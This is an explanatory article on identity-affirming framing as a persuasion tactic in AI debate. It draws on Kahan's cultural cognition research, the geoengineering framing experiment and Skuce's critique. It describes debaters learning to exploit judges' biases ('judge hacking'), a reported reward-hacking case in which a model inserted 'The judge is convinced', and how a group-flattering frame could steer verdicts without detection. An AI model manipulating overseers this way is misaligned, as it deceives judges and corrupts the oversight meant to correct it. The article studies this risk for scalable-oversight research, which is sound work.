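# Identity-affirming framing of evidence as a persuasion tactic in AI debate

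## What the tactic is and where it could enter an AI debate

Identity-affirming framing means presenting evidence by pairing a factual claim with implications that a particular group welcomes. Members of the group can then accept the claim without seeming to side against their own people. Legal scholars and psychologists have studied the technique mainly as a way to resolve public disputes over scientific matters such as climate change and vaccines. It could also be used in AI debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, often human, decides between them. A system rewarded in training for winning could learn to use such framing on the judge, whether or not its answer was true.

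Suppose two AI systems are debating whether a climate study is sound, before a judge who believes in free markets and distrusts environmental regulation. Both discuss the study's data and computer models. The debater defending the study then adds that, if the finding holds, limits on emissions will not be enough and the world will need bold new technology. That remark has no bearing on whether the study is sound, but it may change the verdict because the judge can now accept the study without conceding the case for more regulation. The opponent can try to make the study harder for the judge to accept by remarking that anyone who accepts it will soon have to accept tighter limits on industry.

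### AI debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers often train AI systems on human judgments of their output, but those judgments become unreliable when a task is too hard for a person to assess. They proposed helping the human judge by adding a second system with an incentive to find fault with the first.

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the verdict is the training signal, so training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning. Because human judges are expensive, Irving and colleagues expected developers to train another model to predict human verdicts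 and let it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. A bias in the human verdicts could therefore pass into the predictor and from there into the answers that users receive.

The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The first must then find a reply, such as an expedited passport service, or lose. The judge only has to follow this single line of attack and defence to a point that the judge can settle, without surveying every fact about Bali. "AI safety via debate" supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide every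 problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, which includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The paper also reports a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge program that could not see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose.

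The judge is an algorithm in the complexity argument and an image classifier in the other result, so neither involves a judge with loyalties. Irving and colleagues saw this gap and asked whether people might just believe whatever they want to hear. They meant belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. They thought the best debaters would probably learn to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise. Identity-affirming framing could plausibly reduce or amplify the bias, which is much of why it is hard to assess.

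Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), credit this baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' version, used in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the adviser argues for the correct answer half of the time, and the judge can question it over three rounds before giving a verdict. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where nobody argues back. A flattering frame would therefore go unanswered in consultancy, while in a debate the opponent can expose it or respond with a frame of its own.

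Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for the failure in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases. Something similar has already happened in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge supplied the reward, a model that argued without an opponent began using impersonation and inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced". A human would probably see through these crude tricks, but they show that a debater can learn to manipulate from the reward alone, without anyone intending it.

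Human verdicts respond to presentation too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AI models argue over detective stories with known culprits, then had one side's speeches rewritten in one of four styles meant to exploit a bias: wordier, heavier with jargon, built on fallacies, or arranged to anchor the judge on an early point. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the general effect of such styles. None of the four styles appealed to the judge's group. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what fits one's existing views, because it was too difficult to manipulate through text alone. Identity-affirming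 framing attempts something close to that manipulation.

### Cultural cognition and the two worldview scales

Research on how group loyalties shape beliefs about facts is the basis for expecting such framing to work. The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2010) opens *Fixing the communications failure* with a 1950s experiment in which students from two American colleges watched the same film of a football game between their schools. Those from the offending team's college reported half as many illegal plays as the others. Kahan claims that citizens treat evidence about nuclear waste or the climate in much the same way.

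The cultural cognition thesis holds that people form beliefs about risks and other disputed facts that fit the values of their group. Kahan describes it in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* as one way of testing Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's older theory that beliefs about societal dangers reflect and reinforce a preferred form of social order. Identity-protective cognition is the narrower idea that people accept or dismiss evidence depending on whether believing it would set them against their own group. Kahan, Braman and colleagues proposed it in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007) to explain why white men in the United States fear various risks less than women and minorities do.

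Researchers in this tradition place people on two scales. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, concerns whether rank and authority should depend on fixed traits such as gender and class. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, concerns whether people should look after themselves or society should look after them. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why* (2008), by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, used 12 statements for the hierarchy scale and 18 for individualism, and respondents rated their agreement with each on a four-point scale. A typical hierarchy statement is that many of society's problems come from the decline of the family with a working father and a mother at home. A typical individualism statement is that society does best when it leaves people responsible for their own lives and does not tell them what to do.

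Together, the scales define four groups, and most of the research concerns two opposite ones. Hierarchical individualists admire commerce and industry and tend to doubt environmental dangers that would justify restricting them. Egalitarian communitarians see commerce and industry as sources of injustice and readily believe that they do harm. Kahan, Peters and colleagues surveyed a national sample of 1,540 American adults for *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (2012). On a scale from 0 to 10, hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The scales capture more than party membership. The average member of each group was a political independent with a mild lean, yet the gap between the groups was wider than party and ideology alone would predict even between conservative Republicans and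 liberal Democrats. However, the scales grew out of American disputes and work less well in other countries.

### Why agreeing with one's group can pay

Kahan and colleagues use two imagined people to explain why someone might prefer a congenial belief to a correct one, even on a matter as serious as the climate. A hierarchical individualist who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City may find that coworkers avoid him if he voices worry about global warming. An English professor in Boston risks the same from her colleagues if she calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither has any real influence over the climate, since no single person's vote or purchases will alter it. A mistaken belief about the climate therefore does almost no harm to either of them, while a belief at odds with their peers' could lose them friendships and support at work. The harm falls on everyone when millions of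 people form beliefs this way and a society fails to agree on evidence that it needs.

The gap between the groups was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. With higher scores, concern about the climate rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (-0.12). If people followed their group only because they could not follow the science, the gap should have narrowed. These are small correlations in survey data, and Kahan and colleagues call their interpretation provisional and in need of experimental tests. As one remedy for belief bias, Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to abler judges, identified in part by tests of cognitive ability. The survey result complicates that remedy, because on questions that divide groups, the ablest judges may be the best at explaining away unwelcome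 evidence.

Judges in an AI debate, unlike the refinery worker, often read alone without their coworkers learning the verdict, and they may be paid for accuracy. Liu and colleagues, for example, paid $4.50, plus a $0.50 bonus for naming the real culprit. If people conformed to their group only as a deliberate calculation, these conditions should remove most of the motive. But the cultural cognition account holds that the process is unconscious, which suggests that people would also conform in private. The survey respondents did divide sharply when answering online, though a risk rating has no scored right answer, so the survey cannot show what a reward for accuracy would have done.

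### Defining the frame

In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues distinguish two channels in any message about science. One carries information, and the other carries cultural meaning, which is what accepting the claim seems to imply about which group's values are right. An identity-affirming frame keeps the evidence the same but changes its cultural meaning so that accepting it seems compatible with a group's commitments, while an identity-threatening frame makes accepting it seem incompatible with them.

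Kahan suggests that individualists would look more favourably on climate evidence if they knew that the possible responses include nuclear power and geoengineering (large-scale engineering of the climate), which to them stand for human resourcefulness. He suggests the same technique would work on egalitarians, who would be slower to dismiss evidence that nanotechnology is safe if they heard about its uses in protecting the environment. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Second National Risk & Culture Study* found that people with hierarchical and individualist outlooks credited the same information about global warming more readily when told that the solution was nuclear power than when told that it was pollution controls. A later experiment with geoengineering tested the idea in more detail.

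Kahan presents all this as a way to get a fair hearing for the best available science, and says the aim is not to win acceptance for any particular conclusion. A debater in training, however, does have that aim. The technique can also work for false claims. According to *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, people are more likely to accept misinformation, and to resist its correction, when it affirms their identity than when it threatens it.

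Identity-affirming framing is easy to confuse with three other techniques. The first is the source cue, which is information about who is speaking. In their study of the HPV vaccine, Kahan and colleagues attached the same arguments to different fictional experts, whose photographs and book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood*, marked them as belonging to one cultural camp or another. Two AI debaters may well be copies of one model, with no face or biography to serve as a source cue, but they can still frame what they say to affirm the judge's identity. They could also quote an authority whom the judge's group admires, which would be a source cue inside an argument.

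Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. For example, someone who wants emission limits for the sake of the world's poor might tell a patriotic audience that the limits are a duty to their country. This gives the audience a reason for the position, which is usually about what people ought to do. In the debate about the climate study, however, the question is factual, and the call for new technology gives the judge no reason to think the study is sound. It only changes what accepting the study would seem to commit the judge to. A single message can combine moral reframing with identity-affirming framing, and some trials of value-matched messages used messages that did.

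Self-affirmation happens before people see the evidence. In the standard exercise, they write about something central to their lives, such as their family or religion, so that they have a firmer sense of their own worth when they meet a threatening message. They supply the material themselves, and it doesn't have to relate to the topic. Some of the confusion between self-affirmation and identity-affirming framing goes back to Kahan, who credits the method of presenting information so that it affirms people's values to the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, a leading researcher on self-affirmation. In an AI debate, the organisers could ask every judge to do a writing exercise beforehand, whereas a debater can slip a frame into an argument.

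Whether designers of AI debates should worry about identity-affirming framing depends first on whether it changes what people conclude from the same evidence. It also depends on how many kinds of questions the tactic could affect. Kahan and colleagues regard disputes like the one over the climate as exceptional, since views on most risks, from power lines to the side effects of antibiotics, never become signs of group loyalty. If a debater could attach group identity to a question that had none, the tactic could be used well beyond the familiar political controversies. Another question is what an honest debater may do, meaning one that argues for what it takes to be true and does not mislead about why. Such a debater may face a judge who resists a correct answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and a true remark about new technology might be enough to get the judge to read the evidence.

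## Theory: how a frame could change a judge's verdict

Kahan and colleagues suggest that a remark unrelated to the evidence could change a verdict because people take in a message's information and its cultural meaning at the same time. The cues to cultural meaning include the argument's emotional tone, the speaker's apparent values and the kind of story in which the facts appear. If those cues are hostile, readers may dismiss evidence even though they understood it.

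### Three models of how people weigh evidence

Kahan and colleagues compare this account with two others that dominate research on risk. In the rational-weigher model, the public, as a whole and over time, uses information about risks in ways that serve its interests. If people get something wrong, they need more or clearer information. In the irrational-weigher model, biases and limited reasoning prevent ordinary people from doing this reliably, so governments should leave decisions about risk to experts who are largely insulated from politics. In Kahan's own model, which is built on cultural cognition, people are "cultural evaluators", so communicators have to get both the information and its cultural meaning right.

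The three models predict different results for an experiment that the team ran with about 3,000 American and English adults. Everyone read the same article, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Before reading it, each person read one of three news stories. In one, scientists responded to the findings by calling for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering. The third was an unrelated story about paying for traffic lights.

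In both climate stories, independent experts accept the article's findings, so rational weighers, whatever their values, should find the article more convincing after either one than after the traffic-lights story. Irrational weighers should find it less convincing, because frightening news makes them retreat into denial, and the false hope of a technological fix should make them even more dismissive. Among cultural evaluators, the call for emission limits should push hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians in opposite directions, and the call for geoengineering should leave them less divided than the call for emission limits does, with little change in the overall average. The results fitted this last pattern best, although the geoengineering story narrowed the gap only relative to the emission-limits story, not the traffic-lights story.

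Each model also implies a different kind of judge for an AI debate. If the judge is a rational weigher, a debater would gain nothing by framing the evidence. If judges are irrational weighers, a trick that worked on one would probably work on most, and researchers could find it by testing almost any group. If judges are cultural evaluators, a frame that persuades one may put off another. Researchers who looked only at the average verdict of a mixed group could therefore see no effect, even though many individual verdicts had changed.

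Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017), in *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, point out that people have to accept far more science than they can understand, so they learn from those around them whom to trust. This usually works, and different groups tend to reach the same conclusions, because a group that kept misleading its members about things essential to their welfare would not last long. But when people start using a position on some risk to express contempt for another group, the position becomes a sign of membership, and relying on those around them leads people in different groups to disagree. On this account, an affirming frame could help by stopping the position from signaling membership, so that people can go back to judging the evidence in the ordinary way.

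### A simple model of the judge

Helping a judge to weigh evidence is different from pushing the judge towards an answer, and a formula makes the difference easier to see. The following one is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + g × w + b

Evidence "worth 4 to 1" is four times as likely to turn up if an answer is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a judge should multiply the prior odds by 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the formula, w is the weight the evidence deserves, g is the share of it the judge credits, and b is a shift unrelated to the evidence. An ideal judge has g = 1 and b = 0.

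Suppose a judge starts at even odds and sees evidence worth 4 to 1 for the true answer.

| Share credited (g) | Push (b) | Final odds for the true answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| 1 | none | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | none | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 6 to 1 against | 4 to 6 | 40% |

A single remark, such as the one about bold new technology in the climate study debate, can produce any of the last three results. If the study is sound and a free-market judge has been crediting only a quarter of the evidence for it, the remark might raise g to 1 and move the judge from 59% to 80%. The evidence alone justifies 80%, so the frame has corrected a bias. If the judge was already crediting the evidence in full, the remark might move them from 80% to 89%, which is the right answer held with too much confidence. If the study is flawed, and the evidence favours that conclusion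 by 4 to 1, the same remark could push the judge 6 to 1 towards accepting the study, leaving them only 40% confident in the right answer. Because the debater's words are the same in all three cases, nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the remark had helped or misled the judge.

In the first three rows the judge still favours the true answer, because crediting too little of the evidence only lowers the judge's confidence. The same error can produce a wrong verdict if the judge starts out doubting the true answer. At prior odds of 2 to 1 against the truth, the same evidence should raise the judge's confidence in the true answer to 67%, but a judge who credits a quarter of it reaches only 41%.

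A judge can also go wrong by discounting one side's evidence more than the other's, a particular danger in debate because both sides present evidence. Suppose the true side has evidence worth 8 to 1 and the false side has evidence worth 2 to 1, so that together they favour the truth by 4 to 1. A judge who starts at even odds, then gives the true side's evidence a quarter of its weight (measured in log odds) and the false side's evidence its full weight, ends up 46% confident in the true side. The judge therefore reaches the wrong verdict, even though nothing besides the evidence pushed them towards either side.

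### What this does to debate's premise

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell present the premise of debate as a hypothesis that debate will produce true and useful answers if both debaters give the arguments most convincing to a human. In the formula, the true side's advantage comes from w, the weight of the evidence. A frame instead changes g and b, and it helps whichever side the judge finds congenial, whether or not that side is true.

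These effects do not cancel out, even when the truth pleases as many judges as it displeases. Suppose every judge starts at even odds, sees evidence worth 4 to 1 for the truth, and feels a push of 6 to 1 towards the answer that suits the judge's group. Judges who welcome the truth end with 96% confidence in it, and judges who dislike it end with 40%. With equal numbers of each, average confidence in the truth falls from 80% to 68%. Half of the verdicts are wrong, whereas all of them would have been right without the push.

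Irving and Askell suggest that a judge who has a bias, but is willing to adjust once someone points it out, could still reach unbiased verdicts in a debate. A judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and reject any argument that showed what was wrong with them. A debater's best strategy against such a judge could be quite malicious. Debate would then make strong judges better and weak judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere in between, though they describe the threshold as only an intuition. If cultural cognition works as Kahan supposes, one person could be above the threshold on most questions and below it on the few that divide groups.

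Irving returned to the problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, and debate is one proposed method. The paper treats the human as an oracle, a source of answers that is available to the debate but sometimes wrong.

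Random errors are easier to deal with than a shared bias, because asking more people tends to remove them. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more people with the same bias will make a wrong verdict even more likely. To avoid this, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions on which people are not biased.

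UK AISI considers the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One could then let the debater attacking a claim overwrite the human's answers on up to that fraction. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender could win only with an argument that survived every such set of errors. It is hard to decide which questions to count, because people might rarely be wrong about the questions they normally meet but often wrong about the ones debaters choose.

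Identity-affirming framing is an example of this difficulty. Most questions have nothing to do with group loyalty, so judges could appear quite reliable in a test on ordinary questions. But a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to move the argument towards questions that divide people, perhaps by turning a dispute about a computer model into one about regulation. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI agents that do safety research. Training them against human review removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

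Other researchers also treat human error as a central problem. The Alignment Project's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for reducing such errors, lists prior beliefs, limited attention and biases among their sources. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show, in a theoretical paper summarised by Carro and colleagues, that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, a risk that diverse juries may reduce.

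### When it is reasonable to discount evidence

A judge who credits only a quarter of the evidence may look biased but have good reasons. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviews research on why American liberals and conservatives disagree about the causes of climate change. The usual explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits equally well with people trying to be accurate but differing in what evidence they consider credible.

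Someone who has good grounds for being confident of a claim should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. Suppose one reader is 90% confident that a claim is true and another is only 10% confident. Both think any given study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. A new study then reports that the claim is false. By Bayes' theorem, the first reader should now think there is a 26% chance that the study is sound, and the second a 62% chance. The two readers can therefore disagree sharply about the study's quality without either of them protecting an identity.

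More surprisingly, both readers should multiply the odds that the claim is false by the same factor, 7/3. The confident reader's belief in the claim falls from 90% to 79%, and the doubtful reader's from 10% to just under 5%. The two readers therefore have the same g in the formula, even though an experimenter who asked them to rate the study would conclude that one was dismissing it.

Distrust of a source, by contrast, does lower g. If a third reader thinks only one in ten studies from this source is sound, the report should multiply that reader's odds by about 1.17 instead of 2.33. On the logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the weight the other two give it. The low figure is a mistake if the distrust is unjustified, but not if it is justified.

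Rational people with different values may also have different prior beliefs and trust different sources, so they could easily draw different conclusions from the same information. Kahan and colleagues tested a rational-weigher model without these differences, and they say nothing in it predicts that people with different values will reach very different conclusions. Evidence against that model is therefore not always evidence against Druckman and McGrath's explanation. Their explanation also overlaps with the one based on group loyalty. People learn whom to trust from their own group, so a judge's distrust of climate scientists could come from group loyalty even if the judge reasons flawlessly from that distrust.

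For debate, a judge's rationality matters less than whether the verdicts follow the truth. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Confirmation Bias* with data from an earlier experiment, in which people working with an AI system outperformed both people and AI systems working alone. They suggest that part of this success on a test of factual knowledge probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the system. This strategy is sensible if the system is usually right, but it provides no check when the system is wrong.

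The right remedy still depends on which explanation is correct. A judge who distrusts a source needs evidence that does not depend on that source, such as a calculation the judge can repeat. If the judge is instead protecting an identity, more evidence may not help much, and an honest debater would have a stronger reason to change the frame.

### Which experiments can tell the explanations apart

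Researchers cannot tell the explanations apart by comparing how opposing groups react to the same evidence, because the groups differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, as well as in what they want to be true. This limits what researchers can conclude from the 1950s football film or from surveys in which hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagree about climate risk.

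A common improvement is to keep a study's methods the same and randomly vary its conclusion. Rating the study as better when it supports one's side doesn't establish bias, though, because the example of the two readers shows that people with different prior beliefs should do this even if they have no loyalties. It would be better to ask people for their beliefs before and after they read the study and measure the change. Even then, a small change could reflect either motivated dismissal or reasonable distrust of the source. Paying people for accuracy can show whether they report their beliefs sincerely, but not where those beliefs came from.

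The most informative approach keeps the evidence fixed and randomly assigns the frame, as Kahan and colleagues did with their news stories. Random assignment gives each condition roughly the same mix of prior beliefs and levels of trust. If hierarchical individualists find the article more convincing after one story than after another, different prior beliefs cannot be the reason.

An alternative explanation, not yet ruled out, is that the frame itself might contain relevant information. A reader who suspects climate scientists of wanting more regulation could reasonably trust them more if they recommend geoengineering, because that advice counts against the suspicion. Researchers could address this by having someone unconnected with the evidence supply the frame. The explanation is weaker in an AI debate, because both debaters choose their words to win. A judge who keeps this in mind should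 learn little about the truth from a debater's choice of frame, though many judges may not keep it in mind.

Researchers can also use a question on which the groups do not yet disagree and randomly attach a cultural meaning to it, so that existing disagreements cannot explain the result. They could vary the strength of the evidence to find out whether a frame changes the weight people give to evidence or pushes them towards an answer. Starting from even odds, a frame that raises g from 0.25 to 1 would move a judge from 54% to 67% if the evidence is worth 2 to 1, and from 67% to 94% if it is worth 16 to 1. It would have no effect without evidence, whereas a push would shift the log-odds by the same amount whether the evidence was strong, weak or absent.

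Researchers can run AI debates on questions with known answers, which lets them measure whether a frame makes verdicts more or less accurate. Carro and colleagues also recorded what judges believed before the debate, and about half started with the wrong answer, so the results show whether debate corrects mistakes. But the human judges' beliefs were not randomly assigned, and a judge who refused to change an answer might have been loyal to a group, distrustful of the debaters or just confident. A stronger test would record each judge's group and prior belief, keep the evidence in the debate fixed, and randomly give the affirming frame to the true side or the false side. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test of writing style, altering the true side's speeches in half of the rewritten debates and the false side's in the other half.

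## Climate evidence presented together with geoengineering

In Kahan and colleagues' experiment with three news stories, the frame had a small effect on how people rated the climate evidence. How impressive the effect looks depends on whether one compares the geoengineering story with the story about emission limits or the story about traffic lights.

### What the participants read

Kahan and colleagues ran the experiment online in the summer of 2011 with 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. They excluded 171 people who finished in under six minutes, too fast to have read everything properly, and analysed the other 2,829.

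The climate article was attributed to an invented journal, *Nature Science*, but combined findings from two real papers. It recommended no policy. According to the article, carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that the emission limits then under discussion would not prevent flooded coasts and droughts like those of the 1930s Dust Bowl, and the world would face climate risks for over a thousand years even if emissions ended immediately.

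The recommendations came from the news stories. In two of them, an invented scientific society responded to the article. In the emission-limits story, its members demanded a stricter ceiling on carbon dioxide than the United Nations' target. The pictures showed billowing smokestacks and a group of Indian women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner. In the geoengineering story, the society called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. Artists' impressions showed a vessel spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight, and carbon scrubbers in a mountain wilderness removing carbon dioxide from the air. The control story described a town that made property developers post bonds to pay for traffic lights.

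Kahan and colleagues expected the pictures to strengthen each story's cultural meaning, so their frame was more elaborate than a remark in a written debate. A debater limited to text cannot show the judge a picture of a smokestack, but it can return to a theme over several turns.

Both climate stories stated that the study's researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no connection with the society. This weakens the alternative explanation that readers inferred the researchers' motives from the choice of remedy, though a reader who distrusts climate scientists in general could still find the society's advice reassuring.

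After reading, participants rated how convincing the study was from 0 to 10. They also said how much they agreed that its authors were biased, that computer models like those in the study are unreliable, and that more studies are needed before policymakers rely on it. Kahan and colleagues combined the four answers into a validity score. A score of zero is the sample average, and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A second score combined four questions about climate change itself, such as whether human activity is raising temperatures.

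The item about policymakers is a slight weakness in the validity score. Someone who has just read a call for stricter limits might want policymakers to wait because they dislike the policy, without thinking any less of the science.

### How the ratings changed

Across the whole sample, the stories made no significant difference to the validity score. The average was 0.06 higher after the geoengineering story than after the traffic-lights story (p = 0.18).

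The two opposed groups, however, moved in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists, defined here as people in the upper half of both worldview scales, scored the study 0.17 higher after the geoengineering story than after the emission-limits story. Egalitarian communitarians, in the lower half of both scales, scored it 0.20 lower. Both shifts were statistically significant, but each had a standard error of 0.08, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated.

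A shift of 0.17 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 57th percentile. If hierarchical individualists had to judge the study sound or unsound, and their scores followed a bell curve, a shift of this size would change at most 7 or 8 verdicts in 100, mostly among people who were nearly undecided. Liu and colleagues' rewritten speeches moved verdicts by a similar amount, 8.6 percentage points, but those were real verdicts in debates, and this is only a rough conversion.

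The working paper's regression coefficients also allow a comparison with the traffic-lights story. The table shows the validity scores they imply for a person one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales. Such a person is a more committed member of the group than many of those counted above.

| Story read first | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
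| Emission limits | -0.84 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| Traffic lights | -0.73 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Geoengineering | -0.58 | 0.62 | 1.20 |

The gap between the groups is 0.52 smaller after the geoengineering story than after the emission-limits story. But 0.32 of that difference arises because the emission-limits story widened the gap relative to the story about traffic lights. Kahan and colleagues describe polarisation after the geoengineering and traffic-lights stories as comparable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that discussing regulation increases polarisation than that discussing geoengineering reduces it.

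Among Americans, the coefficient for the gap between the groups was about 2.5 after the emission-limits story, 2.1 after the traffic-lights story and 1.9 after the geoengineering story. In England, the figures were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the geoengineering story may have done more there to bring the groups together. These estimates are rough because fewer than 500 people in each country read each story.

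Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no control condition, since people hear about climate science while arguing about what to do. That is a fair point about politics, but two AI systems could debate whether a study is sound without mentioning policy. The traffic-lights story is the better baseline for that kind of debate. The emission-limits story becomes the relevant baseline if a debater has already told the judge that accepting the study will lead to regulation.

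Each climate story also seems to have raised the scores of the group it suited more than it lowered the other group's. Compared with the traffic-lights story, the emission-limits story raised the egalitarian communitarian's score by 0.21 and lowered the hierarchical individualist's by 0.11, while the geoengineering story raised the hierarchical individualist's by 0.15 and lowered the egalitarian communitarian's by 0.05. These differences are too imprecise to show that affirming a judge's identity works better than threatening it, but they don't suggest that it works worse.

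Opinions about climate change changed less than opinions about the study. Average concern was 0.13 higher after the geoengineering story than after the traffic-lights story, a small but significant difference. This counts against the worry, often called moral hazard, that hearing about a technological remedy makes people complacent. The gap in concern between the two groups did not differ significantly across stories. Participants could apparently revise their view of one study while keeping their opposing beliefs about the climate. A debater might therefore find it easier to persuade a judge about a study's soundness than about the danger of climate change.

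All these figures come from the 2012 working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), reports the same reduction in polarisation and the same slight rise in concern.

### A smaller gap and a more accurate judgment

Popular accounts made the result sound more favourable than it was. The World Economic Forum's *Will geoengineering end the debate over climate change?* (2015) reported that participants became more open-minded about climate evidence after learning of geoengineering. Their average ratings of the study hardly changed. Kahan's own summary, *You can change the minds of climate change skeptics. Here's how* (Good Authority, 2015), said that hierarchical individualists became less dismissive. It omitted the lower ratings from egalitarian communitarians and the similar levels of polarisation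 after the geoengineering and traffic-lights stories, but it warned that the effect might not appear outside the experiment.

Kahan discussed the egalitarian communitarians' response in an earlier Cultural Cognition Project post, *Geoengineering the science communication environment*. He suggests that the geoengineering story showed this group that dire climate findings could justify more large-scale technology, and that this made many of them more willing to question the science. He counts this as support for the theory.

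It is harder to tell whether anyone's judgment improved, because Kahan and colleagues measure success by how much the groups' disagreement shrinks, and disagreement also shrinks when people who were right become less confident. The article was a composite with no agreed correct rating, so the experiment cannot show whether egalitarian communitarians rated it too high after the emission-limits story or too low after the geoengineering story. If the article deserved a high rating, the geoengineering story improved one group's judgment and worsened the other's.

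Kahan thinks geoengineering would still improve public discussion. Egalitarian communitarians remained far more receptive to the study than hierarchical individualists who had read the same story, and overall concern about the climate rose. He also believes that a wider range of proposed solutions could stop people from treating climate beliefs as signs of group membership. A single reading session cannot test that last argument, because it concerns a change in public debate over years.

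If an AI debater defended the study before a panel split evenly between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, mentioning geoengineering would gain it little on average, because it would lose about as many votes among the communitarians as it won among the individualists. Mentioning geoengineering helps if the debater knows the judge's worldview or can guess it from the judge's questions.

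### Skuce's criticism of the geoengineering story

Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story misled its readers. According to the story, the technology would spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of regulation, and limiting emissions was "a wasteful and futile strategy". The story contained no hint that geoengineering might fail or do harm.

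According to Skuce, even enthusiasts do not describe geoengineering this way. He cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that capturing carbon dioxide from the air, as in one of the story's pictures, would cost $400 to $1,000 per tonne, far more than most ways of cutting emissions. Reflecting sunlight could be much cheaper, but it would carry regional and global risks, need international agreement, and do nothing about ocean acidification. David Keith, a leading advocate of geoengineering research, called one version "a brutally ugly technical fix".

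The published abstract describes geoengineering as a supplement to emission limits, but Skuce points out that participants read about a substitute for them. The working paper supports him, because it describes the geoengineering in the story as an alternative to stricter limits. In Skuce's view, the experiment showed only that misinformation can change people's opinions about climate science, which is little help to communicators who must tell the truth.

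He also doubts that an accurate story would have had the same appeal. Hierarchical individualists might like geoengineering less if they learned that it could require carbon taxes, a form of global governance and heavy reliance on climate models. He cites a Brookings Institution poll in which people who denied that the planet was warming overwhelmingly thought that adding materials to the atmosphere would do more harm than good. He acknowledges that his suggestion about hierarchical individualists is a guess, and the poll did not measure how people rate climate evidence. Still, the poll gives some reason to expect that a realistic story would have a weaker effect.

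One reader defended the study in the comments, arguing that the researchers had to invent a solution to test their idea. Skuce replied that he didn't mind the fiction, but objected to the paper drawing conclusions about real information on geoengineering from a story that bore no resemblance to reality.

Skuce's criticism doesn't refute the psychological finding, because the groups did respond differently to the stories. It mainly limits what the experiment can show about an honest debater, who would have to mention the costs and risks and might lose much of the effect. A debater rewarded only for winning could omit them, and would probably write something close to the rosy story in the experiment.

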